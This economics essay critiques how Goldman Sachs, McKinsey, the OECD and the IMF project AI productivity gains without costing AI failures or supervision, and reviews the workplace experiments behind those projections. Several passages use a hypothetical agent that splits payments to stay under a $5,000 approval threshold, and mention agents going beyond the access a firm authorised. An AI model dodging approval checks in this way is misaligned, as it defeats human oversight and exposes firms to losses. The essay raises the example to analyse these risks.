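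Briggs had not changed the forecast when Goldman Sachs interviewed him in 2024, because it assumed no boost before 2027. Only about 5% of companies were using generative AI in regular production, though studies of specific uses had found an average productivity gain of about 25%. He listed privacy and security among the worries that kept other companies from adopting it. In the forecast, then, a security problem can delay the gain but causes no losses once a company has started using AI.

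By November 2025, companies were adopting AI faster than Goldman Sachs had expected, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported in March that the bank's economists had found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but had found gains of about 30% in two particular uses.

Goldman Sachs' long-run assumptions barely changed. *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), also from March, still estimates that AI could automate tasks that take up 25% of US work hours, and projects that it would displace 6 to 7% of workers over about ten years. Briggs saw the speed of the transition as the main open question. Spread over a decade, the displacement would raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points, and a faster transition would do more damage.

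The most recent of these statements is Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026), a page from the bank's wealth management arm that features Hatzius. It puts AI's current net contribution to measured US growth at about 0.1 percentage points and makes the larger gains depend on widespread adoption by businesses.

The estimated share of work that AI could automate is the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though chatbots have given way to agents. One explanation is that the original estimate already accounted for what AI would eventually be able to do, so better systems were no reason to raise it. But it didn't account in the same way for what those systems might do wrong. The firm studies behind the original 1.5 points came out between 2019 and 2022.

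### McKinsey's two methods

McKinsey made two calculations in 2023. The first covered 63 use cases, meaning particular problems that a company could solve with generative AI. For example, a retailer might use it to write personalised marketing emails. The value would be the money saved on writing them plus any extra revenue from emails that worked better. About three-quarters of the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

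The second calculation covered all work. McKinsey's analysts divided some 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities and estimated when technology could perform each one, based on when it would match human performance in the abilities the work requires. In 2017 they had expected technology to reach median human performance in understanding language in 2027 at the earliest. In the 2023 report they moved that date to 2023. Changes like this raised the share of working time that existing technology could in theory automate from about half to between 60 and 70%.

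To estimate when automation would happen, McKinsey allowed time for developers to turn an ability into a usable product, compared the product's cost with local wages, and added the years that technologies usually take to spread. In its scenarios, half of today's work activities are automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. Generative AI adds 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth through 2040, and all automation technologies together add 0.5 to 3.4 points.

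Median human performance is a sensible standard in that it allows for some mistakes. But abilities such as understanding language are only part of what makes an employee useful. A clerk who understands that payments over $5,000 need approval will usually also ask for it, partly out of honesty and partly for fear of losing the job. The invoice-splitting agent interprets the limit at least as well as the clerk does, but uses it to split the payment into amounts that don't need approval.

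For its productivity figures, McKinsey also assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other work that is at least as productive as what they did in 2022. If AI frees ten hours of an employee's week but the employee spends three of them checking the AI's output, only seven hours are left for other work, and the gain shrinks by 30%. If this happened everywhere, the range of 0.1 to 0.6 points would become 0.07 to 0.42.

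McKinsey's analysts were aware of this kind of work. In one of their examples, AI drafts tests for literature professors, who edit them at first and may eventually have to edit far less. That is a reasonable guess about drafts, but editing a test is an easy case because the professor reads the whole test before any student sees it.

McKinsey's 2023 report lists several risks, including inaccurate answers, answers that nobody can explain, bias, and plagiarism in the data used to train the models. McKinsey also raises the question of what companies and governments should do about uses of AI that harm society. It discusses these as open questions and doesn't put a dollar figure on any of them. The costs in its adoption scenarios are those of developing and running the technology, which it compares with the cost of labour.

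McKinsey's analysts expected a large contribution to growth only if firms and governments manage such risks. A projection that assumes they do should include the cost of managing them. For example, a bank that has lawyers review every AI-written letter to its customers may avoid lawsuits, but it has to pay the lawyers.

### Agents, robots and the people who watch them

McKinsey discusses supervision more in its 2025 report on agents and robots. It estimates that current technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, with agents doing 44% and robots 13%. It uses "agent" for any machine that does nonphysical work, so some of these agents are ordinary software.

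The 57% includes abilities that developers have demonstrated only in a laboratory. Such a demonstration shows that a system can do something, but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed in everyday work, such as in an insurance office.

McKinsey places about 40% of US jobs in the groups it considers most open to automation, including those of many accountants, software developers and lawyers. Even where AI does all of a task in these jobs, McKinsey expects people will still have to "guide, supervise, and verify". It also notes that companies are already hiring people to validate what AI produces.

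The 57% can't include much of this new work, because the analysts based it on the tasks that Americans do today, when there are few agents to check. If every ten hours of agent work needed one hour of human attention, the 44% of hours that agents could take over would create new work equal to 4.4% of all hours, leaving a net saving of just under 40%. The one-in-ten ratio is invented, and a bank would probably need a higher ratio for payments than for meeting notes.

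It is less clear whether the $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 includes the cost of supervision. In their summary and introduction, McKinsey's analysts give a single total without saying whether they deducted the wages of the people who supervise the systems. They make the total conditional on companies training their staff and redesigning how work passes between people and machines. That redesign could include good supervision, but companies would still have to pay for it.

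AI could also do some of the checking. McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* finds that employers increasingly ask for quality assurance skills, but its skills index places quality assurance among the skills more exposed to automation. Both could be true if people do the checking for the next few years and software takes over later. Supervision would then become cheap just as agents become common, which would be a good reason to leave its cost out of a long-run estimate. But a second AI system may miss the same faults as the first, especially if the same company trained both.

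The report is more specific about the dangers of robots. It names safety around people as a barrier to the wide use of humanoid robots and calls for progress in collision avoidance, malfunction prevention and cybersecurity. For AI in general, it mentions hallucinations (made-up answers) and a lack of transparency as safety challenges. I suspect the difference is that a robot injuring someone is easier to picture than an AI agent paying the wrong supplier.

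### Is potential different from a forecast?

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey can both answer these objections by saying that they were estimating potential. An estimate of what AI could add if everything went well doesn't have to subtract the losses when things go wrong.

McKinsey doesn't present all of its figures as forecasts. It describes the 57% as technical potential, not a forecast of job losses. Its estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion has no date attached, and its figure for banking is what the industry would gain if it fully implemented the use cases. Tech Brew's *McKinsey report* (2023) called the results educated guesses and advised readers to be sceptical of such figures.

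McKinsey was less careful in its publicity, writing on its blog that its researchers "project" that generative AI can add this amount to the economy each year.

Calling the figures "potential" is a weaker defence for the growth estimates. The 0.1 to 0.6 points a year has an end date, and McKinsey had already reduced it for slow adoption, the cost of the technology and the time needed to build products. The word "potential" doesn't explain why McKinsey made those reductions but none for systems that fail to behave as intended. The same problem applies to the $2.9 trillion, which comes from a midpoint adoption scenario for a particular year. Goldman Sachs lost this defence in October 2023, when its economists put AI into the forecasts they give to clients.

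Even a pure estimate of potential should account for problems that won't go away. If companies need to check AI's work only for a few years while they learn to use it, the long-run potential is unaffected, but if some checking is permanent, the potential is smaller. Suppose that after every company had fully adopted AI, reviewing output and repairing damage still cost 15% of the value of McKinsey's use cases. The potential would then be permanently lower by $390 billion to $660 billion a year.

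## What do the IMF and the OECD assume about the systems?

The OECD and the IMF have built larger models than those behind the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey estimates. The OECD's model includes purchases between industries, and the IMF's models let AI's effects differ between workers and between countries. Both organisations also write a good deal about what could go wrong with AI, but their equations include very little of this. In one IMF model, the danger of serious errors in a job helps to raise that job's projected gain.

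### From one task to a whole economy

In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD multiply three numbers to get each industry's productivity gain over ten years:

Industry gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × adoption rate

The OECD economists set the gain per task at 30% after comparing studies whose results varied a lot from task to task. They measure exposure using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, adjusted for the mix of occupations in each industry. They base adoption on how quickly US firms took up electricity, computers and the internet, and assume that either 23% or 40% of firms will use AI after ten years. Acemoglu also uses 23% in his formula, but for the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating.

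If 60% of the tasks in insurance are exposed and adoption is 23%, the industry's productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.23, or about 4.1%. At the same adoption rate, if only 10% of tasks in the restaurant business are exposed, productivity there rises by 0.7%.

The formula assigns no gain to firms without AI and the full 30% gain on exposed tasks to every firm with it. Real firms would vary much more. If one adopting firm in ten lost as much on these tasks as each of the others gained, perhaps because its AI purchasing agent ordered the wrong parts for months before anyone noticed, the average gain among adopters would fall from 30% to 24%. Every industry's gain would then fall by a fifth.

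The OECD economists use Hulten's theorem as a first approximation for combining the industries, then move to a model in which industries buy from each other, so that cheaper legal advice also lowers costs in banking. The model also includes the Baumol effect. When AI makes some industries much more productive, their prices fall and they can shrink as a share of GDP. Industries that have barely improved then make up more of the economy and pull down its average growth. Between 1995 and 2007, for example, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800%, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

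With all of this included, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth in the main scenarios of *Miracle or Myth?*, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. These are large gains compared with the 1 to 1.5% a year that OECD countries have had in recent decades.

Links between industries could pass on losses as well as savings. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft a loan contract and charges the bank 20% less, but one clause turns out to be unenforceable. In the OECD model, the law firm has become more productive and the bank benefits from the lower price, but the money the bank later loses on the loan doesn't reduce either industry's gain.

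Checking could also produce a small Baumol effect. If AI drafts a contract in seconds but a lawyer still needs an hour to review it, the review becomes nearly the whole cost of the contract, and speeding up the drafting further adds almost nothing to productivity. The OECD model would not capture this, because the fast work and the slow work are in the same industry.

### What the OECD scenarios vary

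Filippucci, Gal and Schief calculated five scenarios. "Rigid" in the table means that customers barely change what they buy when prices change, and that workers and capital can't move between industries. These conditions make the Baumol effect stronger.

| Scenario | Gain per task | Exposed tasks | Adoption after ten years | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | 30% | Baseline ratings | 23% | Flexible |
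| High adoption and expanded capabilities | 30% | More tasks, with AI connected to other software | 40% | Flexible |
| The same, with uneven gains | 30% | More tasks, with AI connected to other software | 40% on average, varying by industry | Rigid |
| Very large gains in a few industries | 100% in the three most exposed industries, 14% elsewhere | Baseline ratings | 40% | Rigid |
| AI combined with robots | 30% | Physical tasks as well | 40% | Rigid |

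No scenario has AI doing a task worse than a person would or causing a loss. The lowest gain per task in the table is 14%, for the industries that benefit least. The pessimistic possibilities are that few firms adopt AI, that it helps only a few industries, and that the economy adjusts badly.

The "expanded capabilities" scenario keeps the gain per task at 30% but increases the number of tasks that AI can help with, because it assumes developers connect AI to a firm's other software. For example, a chatbot that can explain how to process a refund could also issue one if it had access to the customer database and the payment software.

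That access also lets a system go beyond what the firm authorised. The invoice-splitting agent, for example, needs access to the bank account. So the OECD economists count the benefit of connecting AI to other software, but assume the average result on each task is as good as before.

The top of the OECD range is 2.4 times the bottom. Raising adoption from 23% to 40% multiplies the gain by about 1.7, so the larger number of exposed tasks accounts for a factor of roughly 1.4. By a rough calculation, the benefit of the extra tasks would disappear if connecting AI to other software reduced the average gain per task from 30% to about 21%. A drop that large would take fairly bad behaviour by the systems or a lot of supervision. Better systems might instead raise the gain per task above 30%, and the OECD economists leave that out of this scenario too.

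### The later OECD papers

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the method to the other large rich economies. They projected gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries such as the US and the UK. The projected gains are smaller in several other countries, partly because finance and information technology make up less of their economies.

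The differences also come from how quickly each country is likely to adopt AI. In a 2025 presentation of *Miracle or Myth?* that includes the G7 work, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. For the fast scenario, the OECD economists used the speed at which mobile phones spread in each country. Phones may be a good guide to how soon people buy a useful new device, but firms must also decide how much authority to give AI agents, a decision they never faced with phones and one that could take longer than the purchase.

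The newest estimate for the US is higher. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects the gains for 65 industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. The upper estimate for TFP in the 2024 paper was 0.6 points, and its 0.9 was the upper estimate for labour productivity. The 2026 paper also finds that the Baumol effect stays small as long as either customers will switch between industries' products or workers and capital can move freely.

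Trade is the newest addition. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain by importing cheaper services from countries that use it heavily, though they need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive. A company that buys its bookkeeping from abroad would get the lower price without running an AI system itself. But it would have little chance to supervise the supplier's system, and might learn of a fault only after finding errors in its own accounts.

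### Which workers does the IMF expect to stay in charge?

The IMF staff note *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) starts by measuring how exposed each occupation is to AI. It uses an existing index that compares 10 applications of AI with 52 human skills and gives more weight to the skills that matter most in each occupation. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median. About 40% of workers worldwide, and about 60% in advanced economies, work in highly exposed occupations.

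High exposure to AI can help or hurt a worker, so the IMF economists added an index of complementarity, which estimates how likely AI is to help people in an occupation instead of replacing them. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed because AI is good at analysing text. But few societies would let an unsupervised AI system sentence someone to prison, so the economists expect judges to keep their jobs and work faster. They consider clerks much easier to replace. In the average advanced economy, 60% of workers are in highly exposed jobs, 27% with high complementarity and 33% with low complementarity.

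The index does account for the seriousness of errors. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), who developed it in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, reasoned that people are less likely to leave a job entirely to AI if mistakes have grave consequences, as in flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease. The IMF's slides *Artificial Intelligence Implications for the Future of Work* list "consequence of error" as one component, alongside others such as face-to-face communication and responsibility for other people's health. The index also reflects how much education and training a job requires.

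Pizzinelli and colleagues used the result to adjust each occupation's exposure:

Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − lowest complementarity of any occupation))

Suppose a judge and a clerk both have an exposure of 0.8, and, again using invented values, the judge's complementarity is 0.7, the clerk's is 0.4, and the lowest in any occupation is 0.3. The judge's adjusted exposure is 0.8 × (1 − (0.7 − 0.3)), or 0.48, and the clerk's is 0.8 × (1 − (0.4 − 0.3)), or 0.72. The same formula applies to every occupation. The adjustment lowers the estimated risk that AI will replace the judge, but it doesn't measure how often AI would give a judge bad advice or how much harm a wrong sentence would do.

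That is a sensible use of the information for predicting who might lose a job. It also supports the view that leaving out AI failures matters little, because if people keep the final decision where AI mistakes are most dangerous, they should catch many of the worst ones before anyone is hurt.

The argument is weaker for clerks. Clerical jobs, including the one the invoice-paying agent would do, have low complementarity on average, so the IMF economists expect them to be among the jobs with the least human supervision. A clerk who misreads an invoice usually causes a small loss, but an agent that pays every invoice for a large company can repeat the same mistake thousands of times in an afternoon. The index is based on data about jobs as people do them, so a low score for the consequences of a clerk's error may be a poor guide to the consequences of an agent's.

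Pizzinelli and colleagues also warn that the protection may not last. As AI becomes more precise and people trust it more, firms may let it replace people even in jobs with a lot of responsibility. But trust could grow faster than precision. After two good years, a hospital might stop having a doctor review every scan, even though the system still misses rare tumours.

### The IMF's model of the UK

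Cazzaniga and colleagues then used exposure and complementarity in a task-based model of the UK economy. In the model, AI takes over tasks from workers, shifts demand towards occupations with high complementarity, and makes workers in those occupations more productive.

The economists assumed that AI reduces labour's share of national income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as it fell in the UK between 1980 and 2014. They also assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that machines are more productive than people at every task they take over. They fixed in advance how much work moves to AI, whereas in Acemoglu's formula a firm can keep a clerk if the AI system turns out to be more expensive.

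Output rises by almost 10% when complementarity is low and by about the same amount when it is high. In the high-complementarity case, low-income workers lose 2% of their income and those at the top gain almost 8%. In the most optimistic scenario, which adds the productivity gain, output rises by 16% and TFP by almost 4%, mostly within ten years. The economists aimed to raise annual productivity growth by close to 1.5 percentage points in that scenario. They considered this cautious because it was at the lower end of the range in the firm studies that Goldman Sachs had reviewed.

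Most of the added productivity in this scenario goes to occupations with high complementarity, including surgeons, partly because surgical errors are so serious. All else equal, a job in which errors do more harm gets a larger productivity gain, and the scenario subtracts nothing for the errors. The IMF economists could argue that a surgeon who stays in charge gets AI's help and stops its mistakes, and they may well be right, but checking AI's work uses some of the time it saves.

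The model could account for time spent checking AI's work without much rebuilding, because its production formula already includes a number for how productive workers are in each type of job, and economists could lower it. Losses from unsupervised systems would be harder to add, because the economists would first have to drop the assumption that AI improves every task it takes over.

### From the UK to the rest of the world

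Cerutti and colleagues used the UK results to project AI's effects on the whole world. Related simulations had found that AI would raise UK TFP by 1.3 to 3.4% over ten years. They adjusted those figures for each region with this formula:

TFP gain = benchmark gain × (the region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (the benchmark country's preparedness × exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. Preparedness is an IMF index of how ready a country is to adopt AI, and access is the availability of chips, data and other technology. For the US, the formula gives TFP gains of 1.5% in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one. Within each region, more exposed industries get larger gains.

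Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into the IMF's standard model of the world economy, which includes trade, investment and central bank policy. World GDP rises by 1.3% over ten years in the low scenario and nearly 4% in the high one. US GDP rises by 1.8% or 5.4% (the paper's introduction has slightly higher figures), China's by 1.2% or 3.5%, and that of low-income countries by 0.9% or 2.7%.

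With the extra investment, world GDP rises about 1.6 times as much as world TFP, so any loss of TFP would reduce GDP by a larger percentage. If AI failures removed a quarter of the TFP gain in the high scenario, that gain would fall from 2.4% to 1.8%, and the GDP gain would fall from nearly 4% to about 3%.

In one of two further scenarios, export restrictions make it harder for low-income countries and most emerging economies to get AI technology, so their access falls from 1 to 0.5 and their TFP gain halves. In the other, these countries raise their preparedness to the level of the best performers in their group, which narrows but doesn't close the gap with rich countries.

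A forecaster could use the access number to represent AI that people don't trust. Setting it to 0.5 everywhere would give the world only half the benefit. But the formula multiplies the benchmark gain by positive numbers for access, exposure and preparedness, so AI's effect can be negative only if the economists start from a benchmark in which AI lowers productivity.

They list weaknesses in their analysis, such as its simple treatment of unemployment and of the difficulties managers face in putting AI to use. They also say it omits the early slowdown in productivity that sometimes follows a new technology, as when factories switched from steam to electricity. They don't list failures of the AI systems themselves, although part of an early slowdown could come from learning which systems to trust.

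### What "regulation and ethics" measures

The preparedness index is the closest the IMF's global model comes to accounting for good oversight. Cazzaniga and colleagues built it as the simple average of four scores, which cover digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, workers' skills and labour market policies, and "regulation and ethics".

The last score covers how easily a country's laws adapt to digital business models and how effective its government is, since laws need enforcement. Despite its name, it doesn't measure anything about AI systems. A country could get a high score without any rules on testing AI agents, and a careful national testing programme would raise its score only through these general measures.

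Effective government could still reduce the damage from AI. If courts make companies pay for the harm their AI agents cause, companies have a reason to supervise those agents. If regulators can adapt quickly, they might stop a dangerous use before it spreads. In the global model, higher preparedness also leads to larger gains, so Cerutti and colleagues indirectly give countries credit for better oversight.

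The way the index works limits the credit. Each score runs from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest, so a 0 for regulation and ethics means a country's legal system is the least adaptable and worst enforced in the world. If a country that scored 0.8 on all four parts fell to 0 on that one, its index would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and its projected TFP gain would fall by a quarter.

Averaging also lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can hide important weaknesses, although they got nearly identical results with a different statistical method. This may not matter much for most purposes, but it matters more for agents. A country with excellent networks and poor law enforcement would get the same score as one with poor networks and excellent enforcement, even though it could have many agents at work and few ways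 to correct them.

The evidence for including regulation is about adoption. In advanced economies, countries with better scores for regulation and ethics tend to have larger digital sectors. The IMF economists explain this by saying that regulation helps people trust AI. This evidence doesn't show whether AI systems in those countries cause fewer losses.

### The risks they discuss

Both organisations discuss more risks than they model. The OECD's companion paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity, Distribution and Growth* (2024), discusses risks including inequality, discrimination and security. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence promises and perils for productivity and broad based economic growth* (2024) recommends that governments prepare for "rapid, unpredictable developments in AI". The IMF staff note warns that wider use of AI increases cybersecurity risks, which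 can hurt firms' performance.

| Risk | In the text | In the calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | Pizzinelli and colleagues expect people to keep the final say where errors are grave | Higher complementarity, with no deduction for errors |
| Made-up answers | Cazzaniga and colleagues expect fewer as AI improves, which could leave more jobs open to replacement | No separate number |
| Cyberattacks | Cazzaniga and colleagues want regulation to reduce the risk | No loss; general quality of regulation affects preparedness |
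| Bias and unexplained decisions in lending | Cazzaniga and colleagues call for stronger monitoring | No loss and no monitoring cost |
| Unclear legal responsibility | *Miracle or Myth?* warns that it may hold back adoption | No separate number; adoption set at 23% or 40% |

Several of these omissions are easy to defend. Data were lacking, and the economists were often asking which countries and workers would benefit most. If AI fails about as often everywhere, subtracting the failures would reduce every region's gain by a similar proportion and would not much change the comparison between rich and poor countries.

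Their low and high scenarios are also far enough apart to hide a sizeable loss from AI errors. The IMF's high TFP gain for the US is almost three times the low one, so reducing the high figure by a fifth would leave it well inside the range. The low scenario is a poor substitute for one in which AI often misbehaves, because Cerutti and colleagues describe it as a world of slower adoption, which gives firms more time to find faults. If firms adopted AI quickly and found the faults later, the results might at first look like the high scenario.

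*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (OECD, 2026) considers a wider range of futures for the technology itself, treating it as plausible that AI progress will stall, slow down, continue or accelerate by 2030. The IMF has studied how regulation might affect AI's gains in Europe, and held a workshop on AI scenarios in 2026. In the OECD's productivity scenarios, progress means that AI can help with more tasks. If progress accelerates, firms might also give agents much more authority, but the OECD formula would still assume a 30% gain on each task.

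## What did the workplace experiments behind the estimates measure?

Acemoglu's 27% labour saving comes from early studies of writing and customer support, and Aghion and Bunel's higher figure also draws on a study of programming. In all three studies, a person used the AI system and decided what to do with its output. Economists have since applied the results to work that AI would do alone.

### The three early studies

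Noy and Zhang, two economists at MIT, ran the writing experiment in early 2023 and reported it in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and gave each two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. For the second task, half the participants could use ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

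The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with access took 11 minutes (40%) less, and the quality of its writing was 18% higher. About a fifth of the people offered ChatGPT didn't use it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support staff doing their normal jobs. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *CHATATC* (2024) gives the sample as 5,179 people. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports a gain of 34% for novices.

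*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the programming experiment, which ran in May and June 2022. It tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked for GitHub's owner, Microsoft. The researchers hired 95 freelancers and timed how long they took to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request and returns a file. The server didn't have to handle real network traffic, and it counted as finished once it passed twelve tests that the freelancers could read in advance. Freelancers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

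Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. With so few people, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%.

Some of these percentages measure time saved, while the customer service figure measures the rise in output per hour. Cutting the time for a task by 40% raises output per hour by 67%, and cutting it by 55.8% more than doubles output per hour. The customer service rise is equivalent to a 12% cut in time. Acemoglu's average of the writing and customer service results therefore mixes the two measures, but using time savings for both would only lower it from 27% to 26%.

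AI developers have since replaced the models used in these studies. Newer systems are more accurate and can do longer tasks, so they may produce larger savings, but they may also cause larger losses when something goes wrong.

### Short tasks with a person in charge

| Study | People | Task | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals, half with access to ChatGPT | One short piece of writing | Grades from people in the same occupation | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
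| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,179 customer support staff | Answering customers | Issues resolved per hour | About 14% more |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | A toy web server | Twelve automatic tests | 55.8% less time |

These measures leave out losses that appear after the task is finished. A press release could earn a top grade even if it wrongly claimed a toy was safe for babies. A web server could pass all twelve tests and still have a security hole. A support worker could resolve an issue quickly by promising a refund the company didn't owe.

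The researchers knew about some of these gaps. Peng and colleagues said they hadn't examined code quality, which Copilot could improve or worsen. Noy and Zhang left factual accuracy out of their tasks, partly because checking every claim would have cost too much. They expected fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs, though they thought ChatGPT would often still be useful.

The person using the tool could also reject its output. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service operations, the lowest-performing fifth of staff followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the highest-performing fifth followed 18%. Any gain in such a workplace comes from the suggestions staff chose to use, whereas an automated system would also send customers the ones they rejected. Many of those may have been good, since an experienced worker might reject a correct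 reply just to use her own wording.

The participants in the writing experiment were much less selective. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and those who edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. This favours the projections, because removing the person would have saved more time without lowering the grades.

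However, the tasks called for clear, generic writing, which ChatGPT was already good at. A lawyer editing a contract adds more than someone rearranging a sentence in a press release, and much of what she adds is knowledge of the client. When Noy and Zhang contacted participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers.

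### Savings with and without supervision

Suppose a company's staff take ten minutes to write each customer letter, which costs $5 in wages. With AI, a worker can produce and check a letter in six minutes, for $3, so the supervised saving is 40%. If the company lets the AI write and send letters by itself for 10 cents each, the saving appears to be 98%.

But if the worker had been catching one bad letter in every hundred, and each would have cost the company $400, removing her adds an average of $4 to the cost of every letter. The total is then $4.10, and the saving is only 18%. If a bad letter costs $500, the company loses money by using AI. If a bad letter costs $400 but only one in a thousand is bad, the company saves 90%.

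The saving measured when people supervise AI can therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of the saving from automated work. To find out which, an economist would need to know how many serious mistakes people catch, what those mistakes would have cost, and how many mistakes people made before they had AI. The three early studies didn't collect those numbers.

Acemoglu applies the same average saving to tasks that AI takes over and tasks in which it helps a person. This is reasonable for a support worker with an AI assistant, which is close to what Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. It is a much larger extrapolation for an AI agent that pays invoices without anyone reading them first.

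### When the person doesn't notice the mistake

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can recognise a bad answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by randomly assigning 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to write instructions for it. Across 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, the consultants who had it completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

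The researchers also included a complex managerial task that was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those working without it, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*. MIT Sloan notes that some wrong AI answers look credible. The "jagged frontier" in the paper's title means that AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally difficult to a person.

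The experiment doesn't show how often this happens at work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that they had deliberately chosen a task the AI couldn't answer correctly, and that finding one hadn't been easy. If one in ten of a consultant's tasks were like this, AI would add about two wrong answers per hundred tasks while speeding up most of the other work. Many firms would accept that for a first draft of a presentation, but perhaps not for advice on closing a factory.

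Newer models can probably do some tasks that GPT-4 couldn't, so people will use them for harder work, where mistakes may be more difficult to spot. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) concludes from the experimental evidence that the gains depend partly on users' ability to evaluate the output. Forecasters who use savings measured under human supervision therefore assume that future supervisors will evaluate output about as well as the people in the experiments did.

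### What a clean record can't rule out

Even an experiment that recorded every loss would probably miss rare failures. Suppose an AI system fails on a share *p* of its tasks, and a failure on one task doesn't make a failure on another more likely. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

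(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes 900 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/900, so a rate of one failure in every 300 tasks can't be ruled out. At that rate, an agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month would fail about three times a month. If it saves the firm $1 per invoice and each failure costs $300, the failures cancel the whole saving.

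The early experiments were smaller. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, roughly 180 people used ChatGPT on the graded task. Even if the researchers had looked for serious failures and found none, they couldn't have ruled out a failure rate of one in 60 tasks. For the 35 people who finished the web server with Copilot, the equivalent rate is about one in 12.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and small samples are just as likely to miss rare failures by people. A firm can also collect more evidence while using the system. After 30,000 invoices without a failure, the bound falls to one in 10,000, which may be good enough for small payments.

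More evidence helps less if the conditions change. Thirty thousand invoices from honest suppliers are very little evidence of how an agent would treat a forged one. Failures may also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If one forged invoice fools the agent, a criminal can send a thousand more, and the assumption that failures are independent no longer holds.

### Later experiments with programmers

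Studies with larger samples have confirmed that AI often makes people more productive, though not always by as much as the first experiments suggested. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combined the existing studies and estimated an average gain of 17%. It also found some evidence that experiments give higher figures than studies without random assignment. If Acemoglu had used 17% instead of 27%, his estimated TFP gain would have been about 0.42% instead of 0.66%.

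Much of the later research studied programmers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found an average gain of 26%, concentrated among junior developers, in trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. That average gain is very close to Acemoglu's figure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a Microsoft study, notes that most controlled experiments have found faster work, while a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking the AI's output.

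One experiment even found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they had known for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

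The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists who read a description of the experiment had predicted 39%. These errors are a good reason to be careful with estimates that rely on workers' own reports of time saved.

Becker and colleagues came closer than the early experiments to measuring the full time a task takes, because they included the time programmers spent fixing problems that other developers found in review. The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The researchers warned against applying the result to all programming, because AI helps least when someone already knows a large project well.

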